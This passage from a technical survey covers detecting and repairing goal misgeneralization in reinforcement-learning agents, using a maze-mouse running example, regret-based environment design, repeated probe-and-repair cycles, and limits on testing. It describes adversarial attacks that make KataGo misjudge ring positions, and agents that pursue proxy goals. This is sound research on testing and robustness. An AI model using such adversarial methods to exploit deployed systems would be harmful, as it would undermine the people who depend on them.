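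The mouse from the previous section goes to anything yellow, and to the corner if nothing is yellow. A search finds a maze where it fails, with white cheese in a dead end, a new floor pattern and an extra wall. The mouse succeeds when only the floor and wall are changed, and fails when only the cheese's colour and position are changed. It succeeds with white cheese in the original position and with yellow cheese in the dead end, so the failure depends on colour and position together.

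Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, distinguish the smallest set of elements that reproduces a failure from the smallest set whose removal prevents it. The two can differ, as they do for these mice:

| What the mouse pursues | Failing maze | Changes that cause the failure | Changes to undo to prevent it |
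|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow things, or the corner if there are none | White cheese away from the corner | Colour and position together | Either one |
| Only yellow wedges | White, ring-shaped cheese | Either colour or shape | Both |

A trainer who only looked for a way to prevent the first mouse's failure might find that making the cheese yellow prevents it, and so randomize only colour. The mouse would still get cheese by going to the corner, even when the cheese was white, so it could keep following the proxy. Finding the set of changes that causes the failure shows which factors have to change together in training. With the second mouse, a tester who undid one change at a time would see no improvement and might wrongly dismiss both factors.

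Finding these sets can take many runs. Yaacov and colleagues analysed crashes of simulated cars among 15 to 19 obstacles. Trying sets of obstacles in order of size took between 159 and 3,169 simulations, depending on the track and the number of obstacles. Testing 50 random removals first, to see which obstacles seemed to matter, reduced this to between 52 and 2,305. They counted a crash as the same failure only if the car hit the same obstacle. Likewise, the tester should check that the mouse still goes to the corner, not just that it gets no cheese. Otherwise the process might end with an extra wall that blocks the way to the cheese.

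If the agent or simulator behaves randomly, a single run can make a relevant change look irrelevant. Valle and colleagues therefore repeat runs and compare the results statistically. They tested this on a lift system, a mobile robot and a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model. The reduced tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the original tests, because they left out events that had added randomness.

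A tester with many runs can also use statistics to look for a factor related to failure. *RoboLab* (2026), a robot benchmark, moved the cameras at random and estimated which displacements were compatible with success. Success usually required the wrist camera to stay close to its normal position, while the external camera could move more freely. This method doesn't require reducing any individual level, but an analysis of one factor at a time would find only a weak relation between the first mouse's failures and either colour or position.

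A suspected trigger found in one level still needs testing in others. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents built on language models by creating at least three new tasks that keep the trigger but change the surroundings. It attributes an error to the agent's general behaviour only if the error recurs in at least two thirds of these tasks. For the mouse, the tester could build new mazes with different walls, floors and starting squares, all with white cheese away from the corner, and count how often the mouse still goes to the corner.

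## Can an adversary that designs levels during training find the proxy by itself?

After a search finds levels where a finished agent fails, someone still has to retrain the agent on them. Unsupervised environment design combines the two steps. A program called the adversary picks levels while the agent is learning, and the agent trains on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that this can remove a proxy even when only 1 level in 100,000 of the original training distribution is distinguishing. The method failed when the adversary estimated regret inaccurately or could not reach a distinguishing level.

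### Why the adversary should look for regret

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues defined the problem of unsupervised environment design in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). The developer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls and the cheese, and a program sets them based on the agent's current policy. Domain randomization is the simplest case because its choice of parameters does not depend on the policy.

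An adversary that looked for the lowest return could wall off the cheese, and the mouse would learn nothing from such levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried such an adversary. For most training distributions, the cheese was out of reach in about 80% of the levels the adversary selected, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels from their generator. The agents did badly even in ordinary mazes.

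Regret avoids this problem, as the mouse that always goes to the corner shows:

| Where the cheese lies | Best possible return | Mouse's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind walls, out of reach | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In the corner, 6 steps away | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0 |
| In a dead end, 4 steps away | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Beside the mouse, off its route | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The agent gets the same return in the impossible maze as in the dead end, but the impossible maze has no regret, so an adversary seeking regret gains nothing by building it. When the mouse fails to get the cheese, regret is highest if the cheese was right beside it, because discounting makes nearby cheese worth more. Dennis and colleagues point out that an adversary seeking regret therefore tends to start with the easiest levels that the agent fails. Once the mouse has learned to take nearby cheese, regret is highest in mazes where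 the cheese is farther away.

The agent's aim in this contest is to make its worst regret as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\theta}\Big[\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)\Big].$$

This objective is called *minimax regret*. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed it in 1951 as a rule for making decisions without knowing how likely each situation is.

### Three ways to build the adversary

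The best possible return in a level is usually unknown, so the adversary has to estimate regret. Dennis and colleagues do this with a second agent. Their method, PAIRED, repeats these steps:

1. A generator network builds a level by placing the agent, the goal and the obstacles one at a time.
2. Two agents play the level several times. The *protagonist* is the agent that the developer wants to train, and the *antagonist* is there for comparison.
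3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Training adjusts the protagonist to lower this number, and the antagonist and the generator to raise it.

If the goal is out of reach, both agents get 0 and the generator gets no reward. Dennis and colleagues tested the protagonists in two hard mazes designed by a person. The protagonists solved the first in 40% of trials and the second in 18%. Agents trained against an adversary that minimized return solved the first in 10% of trials and never solved the second, and agents trained with domain randomization solved neither.

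PAIRED could still miss a proxy if both agents learn it. If both mice head for the corner in the dead-end maze, they get the same return, so the estimated regret is zero. The generator is also hard to train, because it gets a single reward after placing many objects. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, found that in a car-racing game the generator often produced simple tracks that happened to favour the antagonist.

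Jiang and colleagues improved an alternative called *prioritized level replay*, which does without a trained generator. It keeps a store of levels, the *buffer*, and chooses at random between two kinds of round:

- In a search round, it generates random levels, runs the agent in them without training it, and estimates the regret. Levels with high estimates go into the buffer and push out those with the lowest.
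- In a replay round, it draws levels from the buffer, trains the agent on them and updates their estimates.

The original version also trained the agent during search rounds. Jiang and colleagues show that this can raise the agent's worst regret at equilibrium, a state where neither the agent nor the adversary can do better by changing its strategy alone. If a share *p* of the training comes from the buffer and returns lie between 0 and 1, this regret can exceed the lowest achievable value by up to 2(1 − *p*), which is 0.2 at *p* = 0.9. The excess disappears if the agent trains only on the buffer.

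Estimates go out of date as the agent learns. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) gives the rule for drawing levels:

$$P_{\text{replay}}=(1-\rho)P_S+\rho P_C.$$

$P_S$ gives more weight to levels with high estimated regret, and $P_C$ gives more weight to levels whose estimates are old. Abdel Sadek and colleagues set ρ to 0.1 and used a buffer of 4,096 levels.

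Replay can only reuse levels that the random generator has already produced. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which also edits stored levels to make new ones. After training the agent on a stored level, ACCEL makes a few random changes to the level, such as adding or removing a wall, and stores the edited version if its estimated regret is high enough. This assumes that a small edit usually changes regret only slightly. From one maze with cheese in a dead end, ACCEL could produce many mazes with different walls and the cheese still away from the corner.

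### A guarantee within the level space

Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues states that near-optimal minimax regret rules out goal misgeneralization. Let $G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$ be a policy's average regret over a distribution of levels Λ. Suppose the policy's worst regret is within ε of the lowest that any policy can achieve:

$$\max_{\Lambda}G^R(\pi;\Lambda)\le\min_{\pi'}\max_{\Lambda}G^R(\pi';\Lambda)+\varepsilon.$$

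Then its average return is within ε of the best possible on every distribution over the level space, including the one it meets in deployment:

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})\ge\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})-\varepsilon.$$

The adversary could have chosen the deployment distribution, so the policy's regret in deployment can't exceed its worst-case regret. That worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, which is zero because an agent that sees each level in full can act optimally in all of them. The policy's regret in deployment is therefore at most ε.

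The bound doesn't depend on how common distinguishing levels are in the training distribution, whereas under plain randomization an agent can keep following a proxy if those levels are rare enough. A mouse that ignores the cheese has a regret of 0.73 in the dead-end maze, so it fails the theorem's condition for any ε below 0.73, even if the generator would produce that maze only once in a million tries.

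Abdel Sadek and colleagues also allow for an imperfect adversary. If it always finds levels whose regret is within η of the worst, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η. Conversely, they prove that any policy within ε of the best return on every distribution of levels must have a worst regret of at most ε. A different training method could also produce such a policy.

The guarantee is about return, so the agent may still follow a proxy where doing so reduces return only slightly. With a discount factor of 0.9, reaching cheese 23 steps away gives a discounted return of 0.098. If ε is 0.1, the mouse could ignore all cheese at least that far away and still satisfy the theorem. The theorem also doesn't show whether a given training method will reach a policy with low worst regret, which has to be tested by experiment.

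### What happened in the three grid games

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomization with prioritized level replay and ACCEL in Cheese in the Corner, Cheese on a Dish and Keys and Chests. All the methods drew new levels from a base distribution in which between 0.001% and 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits moved walls, the mouse's starting square, or individual keys and chests. These edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so ACCEL could make more distinguishing levels from existing ones but had to draw the first from the base distribution.

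Each regret-based method ran with two measures of regret. The exact measure used a program that calculated the best possible return. In the cheese games, the program only had to find the shortest path to the cheese, but in Keys and Chests it checked 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests for each level. The estimated measure used the highest return that the agent had achieved in the level. Both measures subtracted the agent's current average return.

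In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method prevented goal misgeneralization when 1% of the base levels were distinguishing, but plain randomization did not. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three games at every share above zero, down to 0.001%. At that lowest share, the training settings for the cheese games imply that only about 16 of the roughly 1.6 million levels ACCEL drew from the base distribution were distinguishing. Plain randomization would draw about as many but use each only once, while ACCEL could store them and train on modified copies.

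The buffers support this explanation. The agents trained on a larger share of distinguishing levels than the base distribution contained, except in Keys and Chests with estimated regret. In Cheese on a Dish, the extra dish grids weakened plain randomization but hardly changed how much the adversary increased that share, and the regret-based methods kept most of their performance.

Regret-based training took about twice as long as plain randomization, 80 minutes instead of 40 in the cheese games, because scoring levels required extra runs. Plain randomization probably would not have matched its results even if trained for just as long. In Cheese on a Dish, most regret-based methods did better after 200 million steps than plain randomization did after 1,500 million.

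In the test with 122 cheese positions, agents trained with exact regret and edits generally succeeded in more positions than those trained with simpler methods, but some methods still had "blind spots". Each method's results come from a single seed, so they don't show whether the method tends to leave the same blind spots.

The adversary does not identify the proxy. A tester could get a clue by comparing the buffer with the base distribution. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of base levels but in most buffer levels, its position probably matters. The tester would still need a controlled test, because the adversary may have selected those levels for another reason, such as their walls.

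### When the adversary missed the proxy

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than plain randomization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to the estimate. Chests are scarce in distinguishing levels, so the agent is unlikely to get a high return there by chance. If it collects too many keys on every attempt, its highest return is no better than its usual one, and the estimated regret is close to zero. Prioritized level replay used the same estimate but was less affected. ACCEL's edits seem to have made the problem worse by filling the buffer with variations on levels whose estimated regret was too high.

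The regret-based methods in the main experiments also failed when the base distribution contained no distinguishing levels, because the random generator never produced one and the edits couldn't create one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tried a version of ACCEL in which the last of 12 edits could move the cheese anywhere, or change whether keys or chests were scarce. This version filled its buffer with distinguishing levels and prevented misgeneralization even when it started with none, with both exact and estimated regret.

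Edits can also undo what the adversary has found. In another version, the last edit put the cheese back in the corner with the same high probability as in the base distribution, so most edited copies of a distinguishing maze were ordinary mazes. The agents did worse than with edits that left the cheese where it was.

### Estimating regret without knowing the best policy

Common methods estimate regret from the agent's experience. Jiang and colleagues describe two such estimates. *Maximum Monte Carlo* is the highest return so far in a level minus the return the critic predicts. *Positive value loss* averages how much outcomes exceeded the critic's predictions, ignoring outcomes that fell short.

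*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested both estimates in a simulated robot navigation task. It compared them with the agent's success rate on 2,500 levels, spread evenly from never solved to always solved. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the success rate, and positive value loss was noisy enough to give high scores to levels the agent had already mastered. Much of the training therefore went to levels the agent could no longer learn from. An adversary that used near-exact regret and chose only among solvable levels did well, so the problem was the estimates, not the objective.

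Their replacement is a score called *learnability*. If the agent solves a level in a share *p* of attempts, the score is

$$p(1-p),$$

which is highest at *p* = 0.5 and zero for levels that the agent always or never solves. By default the method runs the agent in 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores, and draws half of the training levels from them. It beat the existing regret-based methods in four sets of tasks. It needs many extra runs and tasks with a clear success or failure.

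Learnability may be a poor way to find proxies, though. A mouse that never takes the cheese in the dead end has a success rate *p* of 0, so the maze gets the same score as one with the cheese walled off. If the mouse reaches the cheese by chance in 5% of attempts, the score is only 0.0475, out of a maximum of 0.25. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization.

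Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, look instead for moments when the agent was in a promising position and then did worse. If the agent reaches a state from which it can expect a return of $V(s_t)$, the best policy can do at least as well from there. In a deterministic environment, this gives a lower bound on regret:

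$$\text{Regret}\ge\max_t\Big[\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k r_k+\gamma^tV(s_t)\Big]-V(s_0).$$

Their score builds on this bound, using the critic's estimates for *V*, and is zero for any level the agent has never solved. They tested it in mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the way, so that the agent has to find a key first. Few random mazes require this. Prioritized level replay did extremely poorly there with either of the older estimates but much better with the new one.

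Mead and colleagues got their best results by also having a trained generator build each maze as the agent explored it. This lets the generator learn sooner which of its choices raised the score. Its advantage grew when they enlarged the training mazes from 13 to 17 and 21 squares across, but training took about four times as long as with replay or ACCEL.

Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, avoid estimating regret. They make a trial update to the agent's network after it plays a level, and score the level by how far the weights θ move:

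$$S=\frac{1}{a}\lVert\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta_{\text{old}}\rVert^2,$$

where *a* is the step size. For a small step in the direction that improves the return fastest, this is approximately the improvement itself. Real training updates are more complicated, and Yuan and colleagues present the derivation only as motivation. In unfamiliar mazes their agents scored 0.964 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.808 for the best of the older methods they tested.

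Both 2026 papers measured how well agents solved unfamiliar levels, and neither tested for proxy goals. A mouse that consistently follows a proxy would be a difficult case for both methods. If it always walks to the corner and stays there, and the critic correctly predicts no reward, every *V* in the bound is zero, so the bound is zero too, although the true regret is 0.73. A trial update would also get little learning signal, since no reward arrived and the critic expected none. Either score might be higher if the critic still expected a reward in the corner, but Mead and colleagues' score would return to zero if the mouse had never solved that maze.

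These estimates can therefore leave out the return from a good action that the agent never tries. Random exploration helps in the cheese games, where one lucky episode reveals the reward for reaching the cheese. It helps less in Keys and Chests, where a high return takes a long series of good choices. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest using a separate policy to estimate the best return, as PAIRED does. This would reveal the agent's proxy only if the separate policy did not learn the same proxy.

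### When the worst regret cannot fall any further

Accurate regret estimates create a different problem when the agent can't see everything it needs to know. At the fork with the cheese out of sight, the mouse gets 0.81 if it guesses correctly and 0.43 if it has to turn back. Choosing at random gives an average regret of 0.19 whichever branch holds the cheese, and no policy can guarantee less. The adversary could keep presenting forks long after the mouse has learned all it can from them, and the mouse could ignore visible cheese 17 or more steps away, because its regret for doing so is less than 0.19.

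Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this *regret stagnation*. In one experiment, an agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. Some levels showed the agent which lever was correct. Others hid the answer and multiplied the reward by ten, so even the best possible guessing left a large regret. Prioritized level replay with exact regret trained the agent almost entirely on levels that hid the answer. The agent then failed on the levels that showed it the correct lever.

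Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, trains in stages. After each stage, it keeps the agent's behaviour in the levels chosen so far and stops the adversary from choosing any level that the agent can't tell apart from them. A new adversary then looks for the highest regret among the remaining levels. They prove that, if every stage reaches equilibrium, this preserves the original limit on worst regret and never raises the worst regret among the remaining levels. In the lever game, the agent learned to pull the correct lever whenever it was visible.

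Their implementation approximates this by running each stage for a fixed number of steps, because training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. The method also requires knowing which observations could occur in which levels. That is easy to work out in a small game but may be impractical elsewhere.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend Theorem 2 to agents with a limited view. The permitted loss grows from ε to ε + *g*, where *g* is the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve minus the lowest average regret any policy can achieve in deployment. For example, *g* is 0.19 if the mouse meets only fully visible mazes in deployment but could have met forks in training. Their three grid games avoid the problem because the agent sees the whole maze.

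Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They think this is partly because inaccurate regret estimates stop the adversary from concentrating on the levels with the highest true regret. Better estimates could therefore make stagnation more common.

### What the designer still has to supply

The designer doesn't need to know the proxy or which levels are distinguishing. But the designer decides which levels the program can build, and the theorem covers only those. If the cheese is yellow in all of them, no adversary can reveal that the mouse is following yellow.

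The generator and the edits determine which levels the adversary is likely to reach. If the edits can change every parameter of the environment, the designer doesn't have to guess which one matters, but the adversary has a larger space to search, and some useful levels may need several changes at once. For example, the mouse that goes to the corner when nothing is yellow shows no regret until the cheese's colour and position have both changed, so an adversary that keeps only high-regret levels might discard levels with just one of those changes.

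The reward must also be correct in the levels that the adversary selects, because regret-based training can favour levels where it is wrong. Suppose a programming error gives the reward for reaching the corner instead of the cheese in 1 maze out of 1,000. Under plain randomization, the mouse would seldom see such a maze. But a mouse that correctly goes to the cheese there would have high measured regret, so a regret-seeking adversary could store the maze, make edited copies and train the mouse to ignore the cheese in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues recognize that rewards may be wrong in such unusual cases. They suggest that future methods treat the intended goal as uncertain there and look for ways to encourage safe behaviour despite the uncertainty.

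## Does repeating the cycle of training, probing and randomizing converge?

An agent trained on levels picked by an adversary can still follow a proxy, so it needs probing after training. The tester can then randomize whatever the probes expose, retrain the agent and repeat. Under favourable assumptions, this cycle must end after a limited number of rounds. But each assumption can fail, and a Go program still lost to new attacks after nine rounds of repair.

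### The best case

Suppose the tester has a complete list of *k* factors that an agent could follow instead of the intended goal. The argument for convergence needs three more assumptions:

- Every proxy follows a single factor.
- If the agent follows a factor, the probes reveal it.
- Once the trainer has randomized a factor, no later agent follows it.

Let $U_r$ be the set of factors that the trainer has not yet randomized after *r* rounds. Each round of probes either finds nothing, and the cycle stops, or exposes at least one factor, so that

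$$|U_{r+1}|\le|U_r|-1.$$

The cycle therefore ends after at most *k* repairs. For the mouse, with position, colour and shape on the list, that means at most three repairs and a last round of probes to confirm the result.

A trainer with a complete list could also randomize all *k* factors at once and skip the cycle. The reason to go step by step is that randomization can remove useful information, and some factors may not need it. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows this for a simple model of an image classifier. The model adds up evidence from the feature that really determines the label, with strength $s_c$, and from several shortcuts with strengths $s_j$. Randomizing a shortcut in training removes its influence. Let *U* be the set of shortcuts not yet randomized, and let $z_j$ be 1 if shortcut *j* points to the right label in a given picture and −1 if it misleads. The classifier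 is right exactly when

$$s_c+\sum_{j\in U}z_j s_j>0.$$

In the worst case, every remaining shortcut favors the wrong class, so the trainer can stop once $s_c$ exceeds their combined strength, even if the classifier still uses some of them.

Alavi also ran the cycle on a network trained to tell cats from dogs. The pictures contained four planted cues (a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating), each of which agreed with the label 95% of the time. In each round, the procedure measured how much each candidate edit changed the network's output, compared with edits known to be irrelevant. It then retrained the network with the exposed cues randomized, and stopped when no edit stood out. It found all four cues in every run. Accuracy on the worst combination of cues rose from 0% to 71%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals' appearance alone. The cycle therefore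 converged when the list of candidate edits was complete, although this test used a classifier, not an agent.

### Factors missing from the list

Alavi next planted eight cues and randomized only four of them. Accuracy fell by 42 percentage points on pictures where only the other four cues could mislead the network. It got significantly worse on 11 of the 15 combinations of those four and better on none. Repairing the known factors therefore left the network more exposed to the unknown ones.

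A program can help lengthen the list. In another of Alavi's procedures, a vision-language model describes the pictures the classifier gets wrong and those it gets right most confidently, and the differences become hypotheses to test. On photographs of birds with two planted cues, the background and a watermark, the procedure identified both. In one run it found the watermark only in the second round, after dealing with the background, which is a reason to repeat the search after each repair.

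Naming a factor is easier than varying it. With exact edits, the procedure reached 98% accuracy on the worst combination. With edits made by an image-editing model, it reached only 79%, largely because many of them left the background unchanged.

### Proxies that combine factors

Even a complete list does not help much if a proxy depends on several factors together. If each of *k* factors can either agree with the intended goal or mislead, there are 2ᵏ kinds of level to test. A tester could save work by letting at most two factors mislead at a time, which leaves

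$$1+k+\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

kinds of level.

| Factors | All combinations | At most two misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 56 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 211 |

The smaller test saves a great deal of work, but it misses any proxy that fails only when three or more factors mislead. Suppose a mouse weighs the cheese itself and four other cues equally and goes where most of them point. If two cues mislead, the cheese and the other two cues still form a majority, so the mouse passes every test of this kind, even though it would go to the wrong place if three cues misled it.

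The tester can detect this mouse's reliance on several cues with less effort by measuring how strongly it prefers its choice. Changing any one cue weakens the preference, even if the mouse still goes to the cheese. In Alavi's network with eight cues, a test that checked only whether the answer changed found nothing in three of five runs, because the other cues outweighed the altered one. A test that measured the change in the network's output found all eight. For an agent, the equivalent is to record its action probabilities as well as the object it reaches.

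If the effects of *k* cues add up, measuring each cue separately can replace testing all 2ᵏ combinations. In the network with four cues, the effects of single changes predicted accuracy on combined changes almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). But a proxy may not combine cues additively. The mouse that goes to yellow things, and to the corner only if there are none, has no reason to respond to the corner while something yellow is in view. The tester would find colour first and could discover the role of position only in mazes without a yellow object.

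### Repairs that shift reliance to another cue

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, showed that reducing a classifier's reliance on one cue can make it do worse when another cue is misleading. They pasted cars onto backgrounds, placed another object beside each car, and trained networks to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and the object each matched the type of car 95% of the time. Some of the methods for reducing reliance on cues needed labels for them. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the network lost when cues were misleading.

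| Training method | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Repair with background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Repair with object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Repair with both sets of labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

All three repairs in the table use the same method, which concentrates training on the groups of pictures where the network does worst. Li and colleagues tried three other methods that use labels. When given labels for only one cue, each also increased the loss from the other cue. Their own method trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered picture and combines the layers' outputs. It reduced the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, but the designer has to know which cues to alter.

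Li and colleagues describe the effect as greater reliance on the other cue. Alavi's model explains it without any such increase. Suppose the cheese itself has a strength of 2 for the mouse, the corner 3 and yellow 1.5. When the cheese is yellow but not in the corner, the cheese and its colour together outweigh the corner by 3.5 to 3. After the trainer randomizes colour, the cheese has only its own strength of 2, so the mouse goes to the corner even though the corner's strength is still 3.

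The same model implies that the worst case never gets worse as the trainer randomizes more cues. When both cues misled the mouse, it favoured the wrong place by 2.5 before the repair and by 1 afterwards. The car experiments fit this prediction. In all eight cases where a method had labels for only one cue, the other cue caused a larger loss than before, but the two cues misleading together caused a smaller one. A tester who looks only at single-factor probes could conclude that the cycle is making the agent worse when its worst case is improving.

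Reinforcement learning agents may also come to rely more on the remaining cue. In the simplified version of Brown and Young's model, an agent trained on red crosses learns a value of 0.7 for red and 0.7 for cross, which add up to the target of 1.4. If the crosses instead appear equally often in three colours, the same equations give 1.05 for the shape and 0.35 for each colour. Randomizing colour would increase the agent's reliance on shape by half. This increase is calculated from the model, not measured in an experiment, since Brown and Young used a single goal object in each stage of training.

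Mistakes in the altered examples can also undo a repair, especially early in the cycle, when an uncorrected shortcut gives the network another way to fit the wrong labels. In the bird photographs, Alavi deliberately swapped some birds for birds of the other class but kept the old labels. With only the background randomized, an error rate of 5% cut accuracy on the worst combination from 93% to 63%. According to the theory, the tolerable rate was about 3% at that stage and 21% once both cues were randomized, and accuracy in the experiment broke down at roughly those rates.

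### What carries over to the next agent

Each repair produces a different agent, so earlier probe results no longer apply directly. If the trainer starts from scratch, the new agent may differ even from others trained on the same levels, because preferences vary with the random seed. If the trainer continues training the old agent, it may keep values from the earlier stage.

In both cases, the tester should repeat all the old probes after every repair, including those for factors that seemed harmless. The trainer should also keep the earlier randomization in place. Otherwise, a repaired factor can become a reliable cue again, and the number of unrepaired factors no longer falls with each round.

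### Repeated repair in Go

No published experiment appears to have taken an agent with a proxy goal through several rounds of probing and repair. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran the closest experiment, but their adversary chose levels within a single training run, and they had built the proxies into the games. The best evidence on repeatedly repairing a reinforcement learning agent comes from the board game Go.

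*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an attack on KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any person. A trained attacker program gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a smaller group, then captures the whole ring. Amateurs can beat this attacker, which is otherwise weak. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting some of its training games from positions of this kind, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. KataGo then defended well against the original attacker, but researchers trained new attackers against later versions. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports these results. Visits measure how much KataGo searches before each move.

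| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Games won by an attacker trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

Tseng and colleagues ran their own, more intensive cycle of nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest, then trained the attacker against the repaired program. With moderate search, each repaired program usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all earlier ones. After the ninth round, the latest attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, although it had used about a quarter as much computation as the program it was attacking.

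They then trained a separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, which is more than enough search for superhuman play, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The original attack had quickly extended to high levels of search, so the nine rounds made the program harder to beat but did not make it safe.

Nearly all the successful attacks used a ring of stones, with variations in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the group inside it. People find these variations minor and no harder to defend against, but the repaired programs did not generalize smoothly across them. Training a new program with another type of network didn't remove the weakness either. A program built on a vision transformer lost 78% of its games to an attacker of this kind.

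These failures differ from goal misgeneralization, because KataGo still plays to win but misjudges the position. The maze trainer can also draw the cheese's position from every square, whereas each Go repair used particular positions or a particular attacker. If the trainer added only the mazes where the mouse failed, as in the Go repairs, the mouse might learn exceptions for those mazes. Randomizing the whole range of a factor is closer to what the convergence argument assumes.

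Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, and they think that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. The main obstacle was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

### How many environments rule out misleading features

Related theoretical work examines how many different training environments a learner needs to tell stable features from misleading ones. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposed searching for features on which the same predictor is best in every environment. Its theorem requires a number of environments proportional to the size of the model, but two were often enough in its experiments.

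Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a less hopeful answer. In their model, the relation between the label and some features is the same everywhere, while the relation with *d* other features changes from one environment to the next. For linear predictors, the method recovers only the stable features if the number of environments *E* satisfies

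$$E>d.$$

If there are *d* misleading features and *d* or fewer environments, the method relies on misleading features. Roughly speaking, each environment rules out some combinations of them, and with too few environments, some combination that looks stable always remains. With 100 misleading features, the learner needs at least 101 environments.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, for non-linear predictors such as neural networks, the method can fail unless the training environments roughly cover those where the predictor will later be used. A predictor may be almost identical to the ideal one in training and still get nearly everything wrong in environments where the misleading correlations are reversed.

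Far fewer environments can be enough if the misleading features vary partly at random in each one, as Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) assume in *Iterative Feature Matching*. In each round, their method compares a small set of new environments and discards combinations of features that behave differently among them. A misleading combination may look stable in one set by chance, but it is unlikely to look stable in the next. The number of environments needed then grows only with the logarithm of *d*, so doubling the number of misleading features adds a roughly constant number of environments. Under the same assumptions, ordinary training and invariant risk minimization can still fail with *d* or fewer environments.

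According to *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), the stable features can be identified only if every misleading component differs between at least some of the environments. Fewer environments can be enough if the variation has a simple structure.

These results concern classifiers that learn from environments they are given. A tester who controls the levels can vary many factors at once, so needing *d* + 1 environments does not mean needing *d* + 1 rounds of repair. But this control helps only with the factors that the tester varies.

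### When to stop

A tester will eventually run a set of probes in which the agent never fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean probes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence:

$$p\le1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For example, 300 clean probes limit the failure rate to about 1%, and 3,000 limit it to about 0.1%. Uesato and colleagues describe how much testing rare disasters require. If a self-driving car is worth using only if it crashes less than once in 100 million miles, random testing takes at least 100 million miles of driving. By the formula above, 95% confidence takes 300 million miles without a crash.

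The limit applies only to levels drawn independently from the same distribution as the probes. Suppose colour and position both mislead in 1% of the probes. A run of 3,000 probes without a failure then contains only about 30 such levels, so the mouse could still fail in almost 10% of levels of this kind. If these levels are common in deployment, the failure rate there could be far above the overall limit of 0.1%. The tester can avoid this problem by running enough probes for each combination and reporting a separate limit for each.

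Repeating the cycle also gives a bad agent more chances to pass. If ten agents each have a failure rate of 3/*n*, the chance that at least one of them passes all *n* probes is about 40%. To keep the total risk at 5% over ten rounds, the tester should allow only 0.5% per round, which raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 5.3/*n*.

Probes that the trainer has used for repair cannot count towards this limit. The agent has trained on those levels, so it may have learned the right response to them while still following the proxy elsewhere. The ninth Go program would have looked safe to a tester who tried only the eight attackers from earlier rounds. Alavi's method for certifying a repaired classifier likewise requires data that was not used to find the shortcuts, and a separate check of the altered pictures. Even then, the certificate covers only the kinds of edit that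 the search found, and only one at a time.

The tester should therefore set some probes aside before the cycle begins and run them only on the final agent. If that agent fails and the trainer uses the failures for another repair, the next agent needs a new set of probes. A program can generate new mazes with almost no effort, but they vary only the factors that its author thought of. A second tester who has not seen the earlier results can suggest other factors.

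## Do perturbation tests work on language-model agents?

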